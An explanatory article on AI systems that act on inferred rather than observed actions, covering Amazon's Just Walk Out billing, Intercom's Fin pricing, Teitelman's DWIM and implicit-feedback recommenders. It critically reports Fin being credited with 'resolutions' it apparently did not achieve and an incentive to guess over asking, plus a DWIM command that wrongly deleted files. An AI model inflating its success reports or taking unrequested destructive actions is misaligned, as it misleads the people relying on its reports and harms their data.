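# AI systems that act on predicted intent instead of observed action

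## Observed actions, inferred actions and inferred wishes

Most software charges a card or places an order only after a definite act, such as a tap on a "buy" button. Some AI systems instead estimate what a person did or wants, and then bill, recommend or buy based on that estimate. Examples include shops without tills, recommendation feeds and AI agents that shop for users. This saves people effort when the estimate is right, but if it is wrong, a customer may pay for milk they left on the shelf or receive milk they did not want.

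There are three ways a customer might buy that milk. In an ordinary shop, the customer scans the carton and the till records the barcode. The scan is an *observed action*, something a person did that the system recorded directly. In a shop without tills, cameras film the customer, and software works out that the carton left the shelf in that customer's hand. The charge is based on an *inferred action*, something the system estimates that a person did. In the third case, the customer stays at home, and a shopping agent with access to past orders calculates that the household has probably run out and orders a carton. The purchase is based on *inferred intent*, something the system estimates that a person wants or would agree to.

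Even an observed action can be recorded wrongly or made by accident, as when a scanner misreads a barcode or a thumb lands on "buy". But the customer at the till, unlike the other two, has done something that ordinarily means "I am buying this", and usually sees the price a moment later.

### From signal to correction

The camera shop and the shopping agent have little hardware in common, but both go through the same five steps:

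1. Signal: the system collects evidence. In the shop this is video. For the agent it may be a message, a calendar or a list of past orders.
2. Estimate: software turns the evidence into a claim that it holds with some degree of confidence, such as "this customer took one carton" or "this household needs milk".
3. Threshold: a rule compares the confidence with a cut-off. Above the cut-off the system goes ahead. Below it, the system gathers more evidence, asks someone or drops the matter.
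4. Act: the system charges the card or places the order.
5. Correction: someone spots a mistake and gets a refund, returns the goods or changes the record.

Amazon's description of the newest, camera-only version of its Just Walk Out system illustrates the early steps. The software takes in a map of the store, pictures of the products and video from several cameras. For a routine event, it directly predicts the time, place, product and quantity. If something blocks the view, or a customer keeps picking things up and putting them back, the software switches to a slower mode and searches the footage for more evidence. It then produces a receipt.

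To *settle* on an estimate is to treat it as fact and act on it. Suppose the software is 95% confident that a customer took the milk. If it settles, the receipt lists one carton at full price and omits the remaining 5% of doubt. For a basket of twenty such items, if the confidence figures are accurate and the errors are independent, the receipt will have one wrong line on average and only about a 36% chance of being fully correct. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic holds for any system that settles item by item. The software could instead leave a doubtful item off the bill or ask the customer about it.

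### Records of acts and guesses about wants

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe used a shopping trip to distinguish two kinds of mistake. A shopper fills a basket from a list, while a detective follows and writes down whatever the shopper puts in it. Both lists should match the basket. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) explains, the detective fixes a mismatch by changing the list, while the shopper fixes one by changing what is in the basket. Philosophers now call this a difference in "direction of fit".

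Like the detective, the shop with cameras has to record what the customer actually took. If the receipt lists two cartons and the customer took one, the receipt is wrong, and a clear enough recording would prove it. Such proof may be hard to get, but how many cartons the customer took is still a matter of fact.

A shopping agent predicts what the shopper wants, writes a list, and fills the basket from it. If the agent lists milk and the shop sends cream, the basket doesn't match the list and the order record shows the error. But if the customer didn't want milk, the list and the basket still match, so the record shows no error. The agent misjudged what the customer wanted, which can't be observed directly.

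People also don't always have a definite want for a system to infer. Anscombe also observed that a person does one thing under several descriptions. The same arm movement is both pumping water and refilling the house supply, and each further "why?" brings out another description. Similarly, if a shop runs out of oat milk, the right substitute depends on why the customer ordered it, which the order history doesn't show. Cow's milk may be fine for someone who mildly prefers oat milk in coffee, but not for someone with a dairy allergy.

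People's wishes also change. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research in psychology and economics and concludes that preferences come in layers, from momentary urges through practical goals to long-term commitments and values, and that these layers can conflict. People often plan to wait for a better reward while both options are far off, then switch to the immediate one as the moment approaches. Hunger also changes what appeals to them. So an agent that stocks a customer's kitchen could follow their Sunday plan to eat less sugar or satisfy their craving on Thursday night, and either choice would match a preference they really had that week.

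Some wants form only when a person has something to react to. *Papers on Interlisp-D* (Sheil and Masinter, 1983) includes an essay by Sheil on software projects whose clients could not specify what they needed, however long the developers questioned them. In one example, newspaper layout editors complain that a new system doesn't "feel right" because they can no longer physically handle the copy, and even in hindsight it is unclear why this bothers them. Sheil recommends building something, letting the client try it, and then changing it. This is a reasonable argument for acting on a guess about what someone wants, provided the action is easy to undo.

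Asking people what they want can also mislead, because how a question is asked can shape the answer. Kanwal and Tran cite the well-known finding that people rate a medical treatment more favourably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. People also express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them.

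People do sometimes know what they want. According to the research that Kanwal and Tran review, making a choice changes a person's preferences mostly when those preferences were already weak or uncertain. A household that has bought the same milk every Friday for three years has a fairly firm preference, and an agent's guess about it is almost as easy to check as a receipt. Preferences about a holiday or a present for a friend tend to be less firm, so guesses about them are harder to check.

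Past behaviour can also be a poor guide to what a person wants. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes following a person's expressed intentions from following their "revealed preferences", the preferences their behaviour suggests. Its objections to relying on revealed preferences include that people can prefer things that harm them and that preferences adapt to circumstances. For example, someone who always buys the cheapest milk may like it, or may have stopped considering anything else.

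### Why software has to guess

Some guessing is still unavoidable. The instruction "Buy milk" leaves out the size, the fat content, the brand, the shop, the delivery time and the most the customer would pay. A program that never guessed would have to ask about all six before buying one carton, and most people would rather buy the milk themselves.

People leave out parts of an instruction even when they have all of it in front of them. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites an experiment in which annotators had to reproduce complete instructions through a chat interface. They conveyed the whole instruction only 34% of the time.

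Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how well language models fill such gaps. They drew up 60 requirements for three tasks (explaining code, advising travellers and describing products) and wrote prompts that each stated only half of a task's requirements. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for format requirements but 22.9% for requirements that apply only in certain situations, such as warning a traveller about bad weather. When a purchase goes wrong, the missed requirement would usually be of this second kind too.

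Stating every requirement in the prompt did not solve the problem. Accuracy fell by as much as 19% as the prompts stated more requirements, partly because the models struggled to follow so many at once. Yang and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact percentages are out of date, and the stronger models already guessed better. Updates can also remove good guesses that users have come to rely on. When a developer replaced one version of a model with the next, accuracy dropped by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the rate for stated ones.

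The practical question is which gaps a system should fill by itself and what it should get from the person first. It can get approval, or something that resembles it, in several ways that are easy to confuse.

A *confirmation* is a request for the person to approve a specific act before the system does it, such as "Order one litre of whole milk for $3, arriving tomorrow?" A *clarifying question* is a request for missing information about what the person wants, such as "Whole or skimmed?" Someone who answers "whole" has said which milk they want, but they have not agreed to the price and may not have agreed to buy anything.

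*Standing permission* covers a class of future acts, as when a customer tells an agent, "Reorder milk whenever we run out, up to $4." The customer has approved the rule but will not see each order in advance, so the agent still has to estimate whether the household has run out.

A system can also treat silence as agreement. It announces what it is about to do, waits, and goes ahead unless the person objects. This resembles confirmation, but the system is only inferring that the person agrees. Silence is much weaker evidence than an explicit yes, because a person who never saw the message is also silent.

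### DWIM

All four appear in error-correcting software that Warren Teitelman named DWIM, for "Do What I Mean". According to Xerox's *1983 Interlisp Reference Manual*, he added it in 1968 to one version of Lisp, a programming language with a long history in AI research.

DWIM started up when a program hit an error such as an unknown function name. It compared the unknown word with names the programmer had been using, picked the closest match and continued running the program. It also accounted for common typing mistakes. In an example from the Interlisp-D Reference Manual's chapter *DWIM*, a programmer defines a factorial function but makes several typing mistakes, including missing the shift key and typing a 9 instead of a left parenthesis. When the programmer asks for the factorial of 3, DWIM repairs the five errors that come up, and the computation returns 6. The repairs stay in the program,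 so the same errors do not recur.

DWIM corrected a freshly typed command at once and printed a notice, but before altering a stored program it showed the change and waited for approval (Teitelman, 1972, *Automated programmering*). Later versions let the programmer choose between CAUTIOUS mode, in which DWIM asked before changing programs, and TRUSTING mode, in which it made most such changes without asking. A few kinds of repair, such as fixing a 9 confused with a parenthesis, required approval in either mode.

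If a programmer had put the last branch of a conditional statement in the wrong place, DWIM could move it back. It could not determine whether that branch would have run, so it asked whether to continue with the branch.

DWIM also acted when the user didn't reply. After a set number of seconds, it chose the default answer, which was initially "yes" for spelling corrections. It waited three times as long before repairing parentheses, and the user could stop the timer by pressing the space bar. Teitelman's example is a user who starts a computation and leaves the room. That user has not agreed to anything but returns to a finished computation, which is presumably what they wanted.

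Teitelman and a colleague, Larry Masinter, later defended the general approach in an article that Sheil and Masinter reprinted. The two colleagues wanted programmers to feel that they were conversing with the system, and thought it wrong to interrupt them over an obvious correction. Some adjustments were so small that the system made them without telling the user. Users could switch DWIM off, and Teitelman and Masinter valued this as quality control because people would stop using a feature that hindered them more than it helped.

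*Evolution of Lisp*, by Gabriel and Steele, records the complaint, made "rightly or wrongly", that DWIM suited Teitelman's typing mistakes and nobody else's. Programmers who preferred a rival version of Lisp expanded the name as "Do What Teitelman Means" and said their own system had DDWIDM, "Don't Do What I Didn't Mean". Teitelman, DWIM's inventor, claimed that it almost never made a mistaken correction. The usage statistics in the 1972 paper count spelling corrections across eleven sessions by eight users, but not how many were wrong, so the claim rests on his own experience.

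DWIM's corrections were sometimes wrong. *Medley for the Novice*, a beginner's guide to a later Interlisp system, gives an example in its chapter "Medley Forgiveness". If DWIM did not recognise the function name MY-FUNCTION, it might read the hyphen as a minus sign, try to subtract FUNCTION from MY, and rewrite the program to match.

The textbook *Lisp in Small Pieces* makes a more principled objection. It argues that as a language accepts more malformed input, fewer mistakes produce an error message, and mistakes that a programmer would have caught easily stay hidden (quoted on a Lisp mailing list in Daly, 2023, *DWIM reference in Lisp In Small Pieces*). Masinter replied that DWIM usually acted only where the system would otherwise have reported an error.

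Teitelman's main defence of DWIM was that an error had already stopped the work, so the programmer would have had to step in anyway. If DWIM guessed wrong, the programmer could interrupt it, type UNDO and fix the error by hand, and be no worse off than without it. The manual describes one exception, a wrong guess that starts something destructive before anyone can interrupt it, and reports that this had not yet happened.

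According to FOLDOC's entry *DWIM*, Teitelman added a DWIM ("Do What I Mean") feature to the command interpreter at Xerox's Palo Alto research centre, where the names of backup files ended in a dollar sign. A programmer typed `delete *$` to clear out old backups. There were none, so the software interpreted the command as `delete *` and began deleting every file on the disk. It deleted about half a dozen before the programmer managed to halt the machine. The entry comes from the Jargon File, a collection of programmers' lore, and the story may be exaggerated, but the fault it describes is plausible. The software should have done nothing, but it treated the lack of matching files as an error to correct.

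The defence of DWIM ("Do What I Mean") does not extend to shops and shopping agents. A programmer whose code has already crashed has little to lose from a wrong guess, but a customer who picks up a carton of milk, reads the label and puts it back has made no mistake. If the system charges for the milk anyway, it creates a problem that the customer has to fix.

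## Billing for what a system infers a customer did

Amazon and the software company Intercom both sell systems that bill for inferred actions. Amazon's Just Walk Out charges shoppers for the goods it estimates they took. Intercom charges businesses $0.99 each time its customer service chatbot, Fin, appears to have solved a customer's problem. Video can often show whether a shopper's bill is right, but the only evidence that Fin solved a problem may be that the customer stopped typing.

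### From card to receipt

A shopper in a Just Walk Out store usually starts by tapping a bank card at an entry gate. Amazon's *Sample Store*, a guide for retailers' software developers, describes what happens next. Amazon's system checks the card and sends the retailer's system a request to admit the shopper, because the retailer may want to turn away someone who still owes money from an earlier visit. If the retailer's system approves the request, a temporary hold goes on the card and the gate opens. According to Amazon's *Pre-authorization Setup*, the hold reserves part of the shopper's credit limit and confirms that the card is valid and has credit available.

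The shopper's only act of agreement is tapping a card, which permits the store to charge for whatever the system later infers they took. Some shoppers found this off-putting, and SiliconANGLE's *Amazon's Just Walk Out just walks out new use cases* (2025) reports that certain airport shops now let people walk in freely and pay at the exit.

Inside, the software has to keep track of which person goes with which card. Amazon said in 2023 that each shopper gets a numeric code that lasts for one visit. The software follows shoppers by how they look on camera and updates its record if, for example, someone takes off a jacket. Amazon says it collects no biometric data. Several people can shop on one card, and a tour bus party of 90 once did. The system follows each of them and produces a single receipt.

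Ceiling cameras film the store, and the software looks for moments when a hand touches a product. Chewing gum and lipstick are hard to see from the ceiling, so Amazon added weight sensors to the shelves that held such small items. If a pack of gum weighs 15 grams and the shelf becomes 30 grams lighter, the sensor shows that two packs have gone. The cameras show whose hand was there, though perhaps not how many packs it held. Together they usually show who took what, but if two shoppers reached in at once, the software still has to work out whether each took one pack or one of them took both.

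The software uses these events to keep a running list called a virtual cart. It adds an item when the shopper picks it up and removes the item when they put it back. After the shopper leaves, Amazon sends the list to the retailer, whose own software works out prices, discounts and tax. The retailer then changes the hold to match the total and collects the money. If the cart is empty, the hold is cancelled. If the bank declines the new amount, the retailer records a debt and can keep the gate closed to that shopper until they pay.

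In this sequence the retailer collects the money before it generates the receipt. According to Amazon's *Frequently asked questions*, shoppers can then look up the receipt online by store and date, and sign up to get later ones by email. Dilip Kumar, an Amazon vice-president who helped invent the system, acknowledged in an interview that shoppers get no feedback until the receipt (Del Rey, 2024, *Amazon's co-inventor of 'Just Walk Out' tech*).

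A shopper who finds a mistake can ask for a refund within 30 days. Amazon's *App entry store test plan* lists five refund reasons that a retailer can record. Four are common in retail, such as damaged or unwanted goods. The fifth, "JWO_TECH_ERROR", is apparently for errors made by the Just Walk Out system itself.

### What changed in 2024

Until 2024 the Just Walk Out software analysed each visit in stages, working out where the shopper was, then what they had picked up, and then how many. Amazon's *Enhancing Just Walk Out technology with multi-modal AI* (2024) describes separate components for detecting contact with a product, tracking items, identifying them and counting them.

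In a chain like this, a mistake at one stage can carry through to the bill. In a hypothetical chain of four components, each right 99% of the time with independent errors, the whole chain would be right only about 96% of the time. Amazon complained that engineers had to do a lot of work for each new kind of situation, and that the software could take a long time to reach a confident answer when something blocked a camera.

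The model that Amazon announced in July 2024 is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most chatbots, and it analyses all the sensor data at once. It converts video, weight readings, a map of the store and pictures of the products into a common format, then produces a receipt much as a chatbot produces a sentence. Amazon's engineers say the model technically "predicts" the receipt.

The new design should help most when one source of evidence fails. In an example from Amazon, a shopper picks up and puts down several kinds of yogurt while another customer reaches for the same ones and the freezer door fogs up. Software that works in stages has little evidence left once the cameras lose sight of the yogurt. The 2024 model can give more weight to the shelf sensors until the view clears.

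Amazon trained the model on more than ten extra tasks, such as tracking objects and recognising actions, and concentrated on especially difficult shopping trips. According to Just Walk Out's account of the later camera-only version, a receipt contains very little information compared with hours of video from many cameras, so a model trained only on receipts can learn shortcuts that give the right total without tracking what happened in the shop. It may then fail when a shopper does something unusual.

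Amazon says the camera-only version matches the older system and sometimes beats it. Dropping the weight sensors makes a store simpler to equip, but it also removes a check that didn't rely on cameras. A weight sensor under the yogurt still works when the freezer door fogs up, while a second camera pointed at that door would have the same problem as the first.

### A carton on the wrong shelf

Suppose a shopper takes a carton of milk from the fridge, carries it to the cereal aisle, changes their mind and leaves it among the cereal boxes. The software has already added the milk to the virtual cart. It now detects the shopper's hand going to a cereal shelf and coming back empty.

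If a shopper left milk on a cereal shelf and the software assumed that everything there was cereal, it would record the return of a box the shopper never took and still charge for the milk. To bill correctly, it has to recognise the milk, match it to the carton taken from the fridge and remove that carton from the bill. Amazon says that its model uses catalogue pictures to identify products even when shoppers put them back in the wrong place, and that the system alerts staff to move them.

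A second shopper may pick up the misplaced milk carton before anyone moves it. The software then has to charge that shopper for milk, even though they took it from the cereal shelf. A system that relied on the store's shelf plan could therefore get both shoppers' bills wrong.

The case gets harder if someone was blocking the camera's view when the first shopper put the milk down. The footage shows the carton in the shopper's hand before the view was blocked but not afterwards, so it could be on the shelf, in a bag or in a companion's hand. The software can look for the carton in later footage of the shelf or from another angle. If it finds nothing, it has to choose the most likely explanation or pass the case to a person. If it guesses wrong, the shop either charges the shopper for milk they left behind or gives away a carton.

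Business Insider reported that in 2020 a reporter named Machkovech left a banana and an avocado outside the restroom of an Amazon shop, changed clothes, and took a few small items on the way out. The receipt arrived several hours later and listed the banana and the avocado but none of the items taken afterwards. The test doesn't show how often ordinary shoppers are billed incorrectly, because Machkovech made only one visit, four years before the new model, and was trying to confuse the system.

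No independent tester appears to have published an accuracy rate for Just Walk Out. In its FAQ, Amazon answers the question "How accurate is Just Walk Out?" without giving a figure, though it mentions that the system can identify sandwiches and keep track of groups. Elsewhere, Amazon says the newest version approaches human accuracy, but it doesn't give the human rate or define an error. The definition matters because a low error rate per item can still put a mistake on many receipts, as in the earlier twenty-item basket example.

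Amazon is more forthcoming about sales than about billing accuracy. In 2024 it reported that the first Just Walk Out shop at Lumen Field, a stadium in Seattle, had 85% more transactions and 112% higher sales per game. These figures are good evidence that people like to skip the queue, but they don't measure how many receipts were right. Retailers could count the refunds they issue for technical errors, but that would miss any mistakes shoppers overlook.

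### The dispute over human review

In April 2024 Amazon said it was removing Just Walk Out from its US grocery stores (28 Amazon Fresh shops and two Whole Foods). The news drew new attention to a May 2023 report by The Information, a technology news site. According to *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*, the report's main figure was that the system needed about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales in mid-2022, against a target of 20 to 50.

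The Information's *What's Behind Headlines About Amazon's 'Just Walk Out' Feature* describes how the story changed as it spread. The original report described more than 1,000 people in India whose jobs included labelling video to train the model and double-checking some transactions. By the time the story went viral a year later, in some versions workers in India were watching shoppers live and adding up their bills.

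Amazon called the claim that Just Walk Out relies on reviewers watching remotely "erroneous". It said employees label shopping data to improve the software but do not watch live video to generate receipts. Kumar told Del Rey that in the early days of the larger stores, staff had labelled a significant share of visits, though not while the system was producing the receipts. Kumar said the figure of 700 in 1,000 sounded high and was "probably a combination" of different kinds of work.

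But Kumar confirmed that people check some receipts before customers get them. If the software's confidence in an event falls below the threshold, a person may need to verify what happened. Kumar called the proportion of such receipts very small and declined to give a number.

Gizmodo's *Amazon Kills 'Just Walk Out' Development, Source Says* reports a much higher estimate from an anonymous former senior member of the team, who said that people had reviewed almost all purchases at launch and still reviewed between 20% and 50% in 2024. Amazon confirmed that staff verified "low-confidence events" but disputed the percentage. Both had reasons to slant their accounts, since the source had just been laid off and Amazon was trying to sell the system to other retailers.

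The two sides disagree less than the headlines suggested. Amazon's denial that people watch live video doesn't rule out people checking recordings a little later. Both sides also agree that workers label footage for training, which doesn't change anyone's bill. They still dispute how often a person checks a purchase before the customer gets the receipt, and neither has published data on it. The 700 figure probably mixes such checks with training work. There are no public figures for the 2024 model or its camera-only successor.

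A high review rate also wouldn't mean that the receipts were inaccurate. If people correct the software's doubtful guesses, more review should mean fewer wrong charges, though it would also raise costs and delay receipts. Amazon could cut the number of reviews by improving the model or by lowering the confidence threshold so that more doubtful guesses go through unreviewed. A shopper couldn't tell from the receipt which it had done.

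### Just Walk Out in 2026

Amazon has since decided to close all its Amazon Go and Amazon Fresh shops and turn some of them into Whole Foods stores. It said the shops had not achieved the right economics for large-scale expansion, and did not mention billing errors. Just Walk Out has kept growing as a product for other companies, from about 140 locations in April 2024 to more than 360 in five countries by 2026. More than 40 Amazon warehouses in North America also use it in their breakrooms. In September, 365 Retail Markets (2026) announced a new site at a technical college in Washington state.

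Most of these are small shops in places such as stadiums, hospitals and airports, where people buy a few things in a hurry. The software has fewer chances to make a mistake with two items than with a weekly shop, and the shopper can more easily remember what they bought. Kumar said Amazon removed the system from its grocery stores because people on a big shopping trip want to see what they are spending as they go. Amazon replaced it there with Dash Cart, a trolley with a scanner and a screen that shows a running total.

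Other designs let the shopper see the bill before paying. Juxta, a company that makes automated convenience stores, asks customers to review their receipt on a screen before they leave, and told Gizmodo that this partly explains its high accuracy. Amazon's lanes for pop-up shops read radio tags on the goods, and PYMNTS's *Amazon Brings Just Walk Out Tech to Pop-Up Stores* reports that screens in the newest lanes show the cart total during checkout. A shopper who checks the list and then pays has approved a specific charge, so the software's guess is only provisional until then.

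### Charging for a solved problem

Fin's charges depend on a harder judgement. A business (the "client" from here on) that uses Intercom's software can have Fin answer its customers by chat or email. Intercom charges the client, not the customer. Most charges are for "resolutions", conversations that count as solved, and Intercom charges for at most one outcome per conversation.

Intercom recognises two kinds of resolution. In a *confirmed resolution*, the customer replies to Fin's last answer with something like "That helped". In an *assumed resolution*, the customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help. Both cost the client $0.99. The rules for the main cases are as follows:

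| What the customer does | How Intercom treats it | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| Says that Fin's answer helped | Confirmed resolution | $0.99 |
| Leaves after an answer without replying | Assumed resolution | $0.99 |
| Leaves after an answer, frustrated, and Fin doesn't notice | Assumed resolution | $0.99 |
| Shows frustration, and Fin passes the conversation to a person | Escalation | None |
| Comes back to the same conversation for more help | Intercom deducts the earlier resolution | None |
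| Leaves without replying to a clarifying question | Abandoned conversation | None |

A customer who leaves after reading an answer may have fixed the problem, given up, phoned the company or bought from a competitor, and the chat log looks the same in each case. Intercom's Fin hands the conversation to a person when it detects frustration, and the client then pays nothing. This works only if the customer shows frustration in a way Fin can recognise, and many people who have given up on a chatbot simply close the window.

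Intercom defines an assumed resolution as an answer followed by no request for further help. A charge for a customer who gave up is therefore correct under the contract, although calling that outcome a resolution is doubtful. This makes a wrong charge harder to prove than in a shop, where staff can compare the receipt with the video.

Intercom can also count a conversation as resolved after the customer has asked for a person. Clients can set Fin to collect information before it passes a customer on. If the customer asks for help but doesn't answer Fin's request for information, Intercom still charges for a resolution. This seems to contradict Intercom's statement that clients pay nothing if a customer explicitly asks for a human at any point.

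### Why guessing can pay better than asking

Intercom earns $0.99 if a customer stops replying after its AI agent, Fin, gives an answer, but nothing if the customer stops replying after Fin asks a clarifying question. When a customer sends a vague message, Fin can either guess what they mean and answer, or ask. The billing rules can make guessing more profitable even when asking would help more people.

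In a hypothetical case, 100 customers each write "My order is wrong". In the first version, Fin guesses what they mean and answers at once. It solves the problem for 50 customers. Another 20 leave without help but don't complain, and 30 ask for a person. Intercom charges for the first two groups, a total of 70 conversations, and earns $69.30.

In the second version, Fin first asks "What is wrong with it?" and 30 customers never reply. Of the 70 who do, Fin helps 56, another 7 leave quietly without help, and 7 ask for a person. Intercom charges for the first two groups, 63 conversations in total, and earns $62.37. Because Fin asks first, it solves six more problems than in the first version, but Intercom earns $6.93 less.

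These numbers are invented, and the result depends on how many people ignore the question. If only 10 customers failed to reply and everything else stayed in proportion, Fin would solve 72 problems and Intercom would charge for 81 conversations, so asking would be better for everyone. The incentive to guess is therefore strongest where many customers leave when asked a question, for example because they are in a hurry or find the question annoying.

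Intercom might not act on this incentive. It refunds the $0.99 if the customer returns to the same conversation, even in a later billing period, so a bad guess may earn nothing. Intercom also wants to keep its clients, who can look up every conversation they paid for, set a spending limit or switch Fin off. A client that finds many bad answers may well leave, and Intercom would lose its subscription and the fees from all its future resolutions. Nothing in Intercom's published rules suggests that it tunes Fin to guess. Charging for every conversation would arguably be worse, since clients would pay even when Fin plainly failed.

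The published refund rule covers a customer who returns to the *same* conversation, but it doesn't mention one who starts a new chat or calls. In a thread on Intercom's customer forum, one client recalled the company saying that it also waived the charge if the customer contacted staff through another ticket within 24 hours, but the client had not checked this. A customer who gives up for good never triggers a refund.

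### When staff step in

The rules also affect how clients behave. *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design* (bosbeest, 2025), the complaint that began the forum thread, came from someone whose company makes photo equipment for places such as theme parks and museums. When the equipment breaks down, the venue loses money and annoyed visitors queue up. If Fin gave such a customer a wrong answer, bosbeest's team would immediately step in with the right one. Intercom then counted the conversation as resolved by Fin, because the customer had received an answer and had not yet asked for a person.

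The team could avoid the charge by waiting for the customer to try Fin's useless instructions and then ask for help. During a server failure that affected many customers, bosbeest said, each quick reply from staff cost the company about a dollar.

According to bosbeest, Intercom justified the rule by saying that a dishonest client could otherwise step in after every good answer and never pay. This is a real problem, since staff who join a chat might be correcting Fin or dodging a fee. Another client on the forum suggested that Intercom waive the charge but investigate accounts where staff stepped in unusually often.

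Intercom briefly appeared to accept the complaint when it announced, at an event on 21 May 2025, that a conversation would no longer count as a resolution if a staff member replied after Fin. It later withdrew the announcement on the forum, saying it had described the billing incorrectly. Under the current rules, Intercom still charges when a staff member joins after Fin has answered, provided the customer hasn't asked for more help.

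In a second thread, *Fin's flawed resolution assumption* (2025), bosbeest counted four weeks of conversations. Fin had taken part in 40, and Intercom's software had marked 16 as resolved, a rate of 40%. After reading them, bosbeest judged that Fin had not solved 9 of the 16. The post gives Fin's true rate as 12.5%, but its counts leave 7 solved out of 40, or 17.5%.

This anecdote comes from a client with a grievance, an unusual product and problems that are hard to document in advance. It also covers only 16 conversations. Even if they were a random selection, the share of this client's "resolved" conversations that Fin had really solved could plausibly range from about 23% to 67%. Other clients in the first thread were happier with Fin, and some said it improved a lot once they gave it better material.

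Nine wrong charges would come to only $8.91. Bosbeest was more concerned about the reports that Intercom's software produces from the same data. A manager who saw a 40% resolution rate might decide the company needed fewer support staff, when by bosbeest's count Fin was solving fewer than one in five of the problems it handled.

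## Recommendations that treat clicks as wishes

Intercom treats a customer's silence as a sign that Fin solved the problem. Similarly, recommender systems, which choose the posts, films or products a person sees next, treat a click as a sign that the person would like to see more of the same. The click is an observed action, and the system usually records it correctly, but it can make mistakes when it infers what the person wants.

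*Implicit feedback* is behaviour that a system uses as evidence of preference, such as clicks, purchases or viewing time. Explicit feedback, such as star ratings, is more direct, but few people give it. A bad recommendation usually wastes only a moment's scrolling, whereas an agent that buys on a predicted preference spends the person's money.

### From viewing time to a preference score

The standard way of turning behaviour into preferences dates from 2008, when Hu, Koren and Volinsky published *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*. They had no way to ask viewers of a digital television service for ratings, so they built a recommender from the viewing records of about 300,000 set-top boxes.

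For each viewer and programme, they recorded a number r, the number of times the viewer watched the programme in full. Watching 70% of it once gives an r of 0.7, and watching all of it twice gives 2. The model turns r into two further numbers:

- Preference, p, is 1 if r is above zero and 0 if the viewer never watched the programme.
- Confidence, c, is 1 + αr, where α is a constant. Hu and colleagues got good results with α = 40.

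Any viewing therefore counts as a preference, and repeat viewings only raise the confidence assigned to it. One full viewing gives a confidence of 41 and two give 81. A programme the viewer never watched gets a confidence of 1, because they may not have known about it. For the television data, where some boxes had recorded the same programme hundreds of times, the team used a version of the formula in which confidence rises more slowly.

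The model then gives every viewer and every programme a short list of scores on hidden traits. It learns these traits from the data and they have no names, but one might correspond roughly to comedy and another to children's programmes. To predict how much a viewer will like a programme, the model multiplies the viewer's score on each trait by the programme's score on the same trait and adds up the results. Training adjusts the scores to minimise the sum of c × (p − prediction)² across all pairs of viewers and programmes, with a penalty for extreme scores. An error on a programme that someone watched once therefore adds 41 times as much to the sum as an equal error on one they never watched.

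A gift can distort these predictions. Suppose a shop sells only coffee, a toy dinosaur and a toy train. A customer buys coffee three times and the dinosaur once, for a nephew. To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses only two traits, "coffee" and "toy", and ignores the penalty.

| Item | Purchases (r) | Preference (p) | Confidence (c) | Prediction | Prediction without the gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
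| Coffee | 3 | 1 | 121 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Toy dinosaur | 1 | 1 | 41 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Toy train | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.98 | 0 |

The two toys have the same trait, so they get the same prediction. The best fit is the average of their preference values weighted by confidence, which is 41 ÷ (41 + 1), or 0.98. After the customer buys one present for a nephew, the shop recommends the train almost as strongly as coffee. A bigger catalogue would reduce the error, since every toy the customer didn't buy counts slightly against all toys. With 41 unbought toys, the prediction would fall to 0.5.

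Hu and colleagues knew that people buy gifts and fall asleep in front of the television. They partly corrected for sleeping viewers by giving less weight to later programmes when the viewer hadn't changed the channel. The third programme in a row counted half as much, and the fifth hardly counted.

Weighting by repetition protects against one-off accidents, but it doesn't help when the misleading behaviour is regular. If a grandmother buys nappies every month for her grandchild, each purchase makes her look more like a parent. Shared televisions may cause a similar problem. Hu and colleagues' model predicted heavy viewers' choices little better than those of most other viewers, and they suggested that this was because several people were using the same set.

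The method still predicted viewing well. Hu and colleagues had the model rank all the programmes for each viewer, then checked how high it had placed the ones the viewer watched the following week. They left out programmes the viewer had seen in the training period, since those are easy to predict. On average, the programmes people watched came 8.35% of the way down the list, compared with 16.46% for a ranking by popularity and 50% for a random order. Removing the confidence weights from a version of the model with 100 traits worsened this average from 8.56% to 10.49%.

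This test measures whether people watched a programme, not whether they were glad they did. Hu and colleagues acknowledged that a recommender is supposed to help people find things they would otherwise have missed, and that this was hard to test without surveying them.

### Clicks depend on what people see first

People tend to click what a page shows them first, which is called *position bias*. *The Ranking Effect* (Chan, Saha and colleagues, 2025) measured it in a randomised experiment with 585 Reddit users. Participants looked at screenshots of Reddit's "popular" feed, each with ten posts, and chose one to three they wanted to read. Different people saw the same posts in different positions.

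Moving a post from the top of the feed to between sixth and tenth place cut the odds that someone would choose it by about 40%. But position didn't significantly affect how relevant, trustworthy or well made people thought the post was. Participants also rarely mentioned position as a reason for their choices, so asking them why they clicked wouldn't have revealed the bias.

A recommender that ignores position bias can treat the effects of its own layout as evidence of users' taste. Suppose 1,000 people visit a page that includes two equally appealing articles, and 200 of them would click each one if they saw it. Everyone sees the article at the top, but only 40% see the one in fifth place. The top article gets 200 clicks and the other gets about 80, so the system scores the top one much higher and keeps it there.

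*Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) describes a way to correct for this by dividing each click by the chance that the person saw the item in that position. Here, each click on the fifth-place article counts as 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5 clicks, so its 80 clicks count as 200, the same as for the top article. The correction works on average because an item that people see only 40% of the time gets only 40% of the clicks it would otherwise get, but each one counts 2.5 times.

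This method requires an estimate of how likely people are to look at each position. Joachims and colleagues got one by occasionally swapping a lower result into first place at random and comparing its clicks in the two positions. If a result gets half as many clicks in fifth place as in first, people are about half as likely to look at fifth place. Every relevant item must also have some chance of being seen, because weighting clicks can't correct for an item that has none. And if only 1% of people look at a position, each click there counts as 100, so one accidental click can have a large effect.

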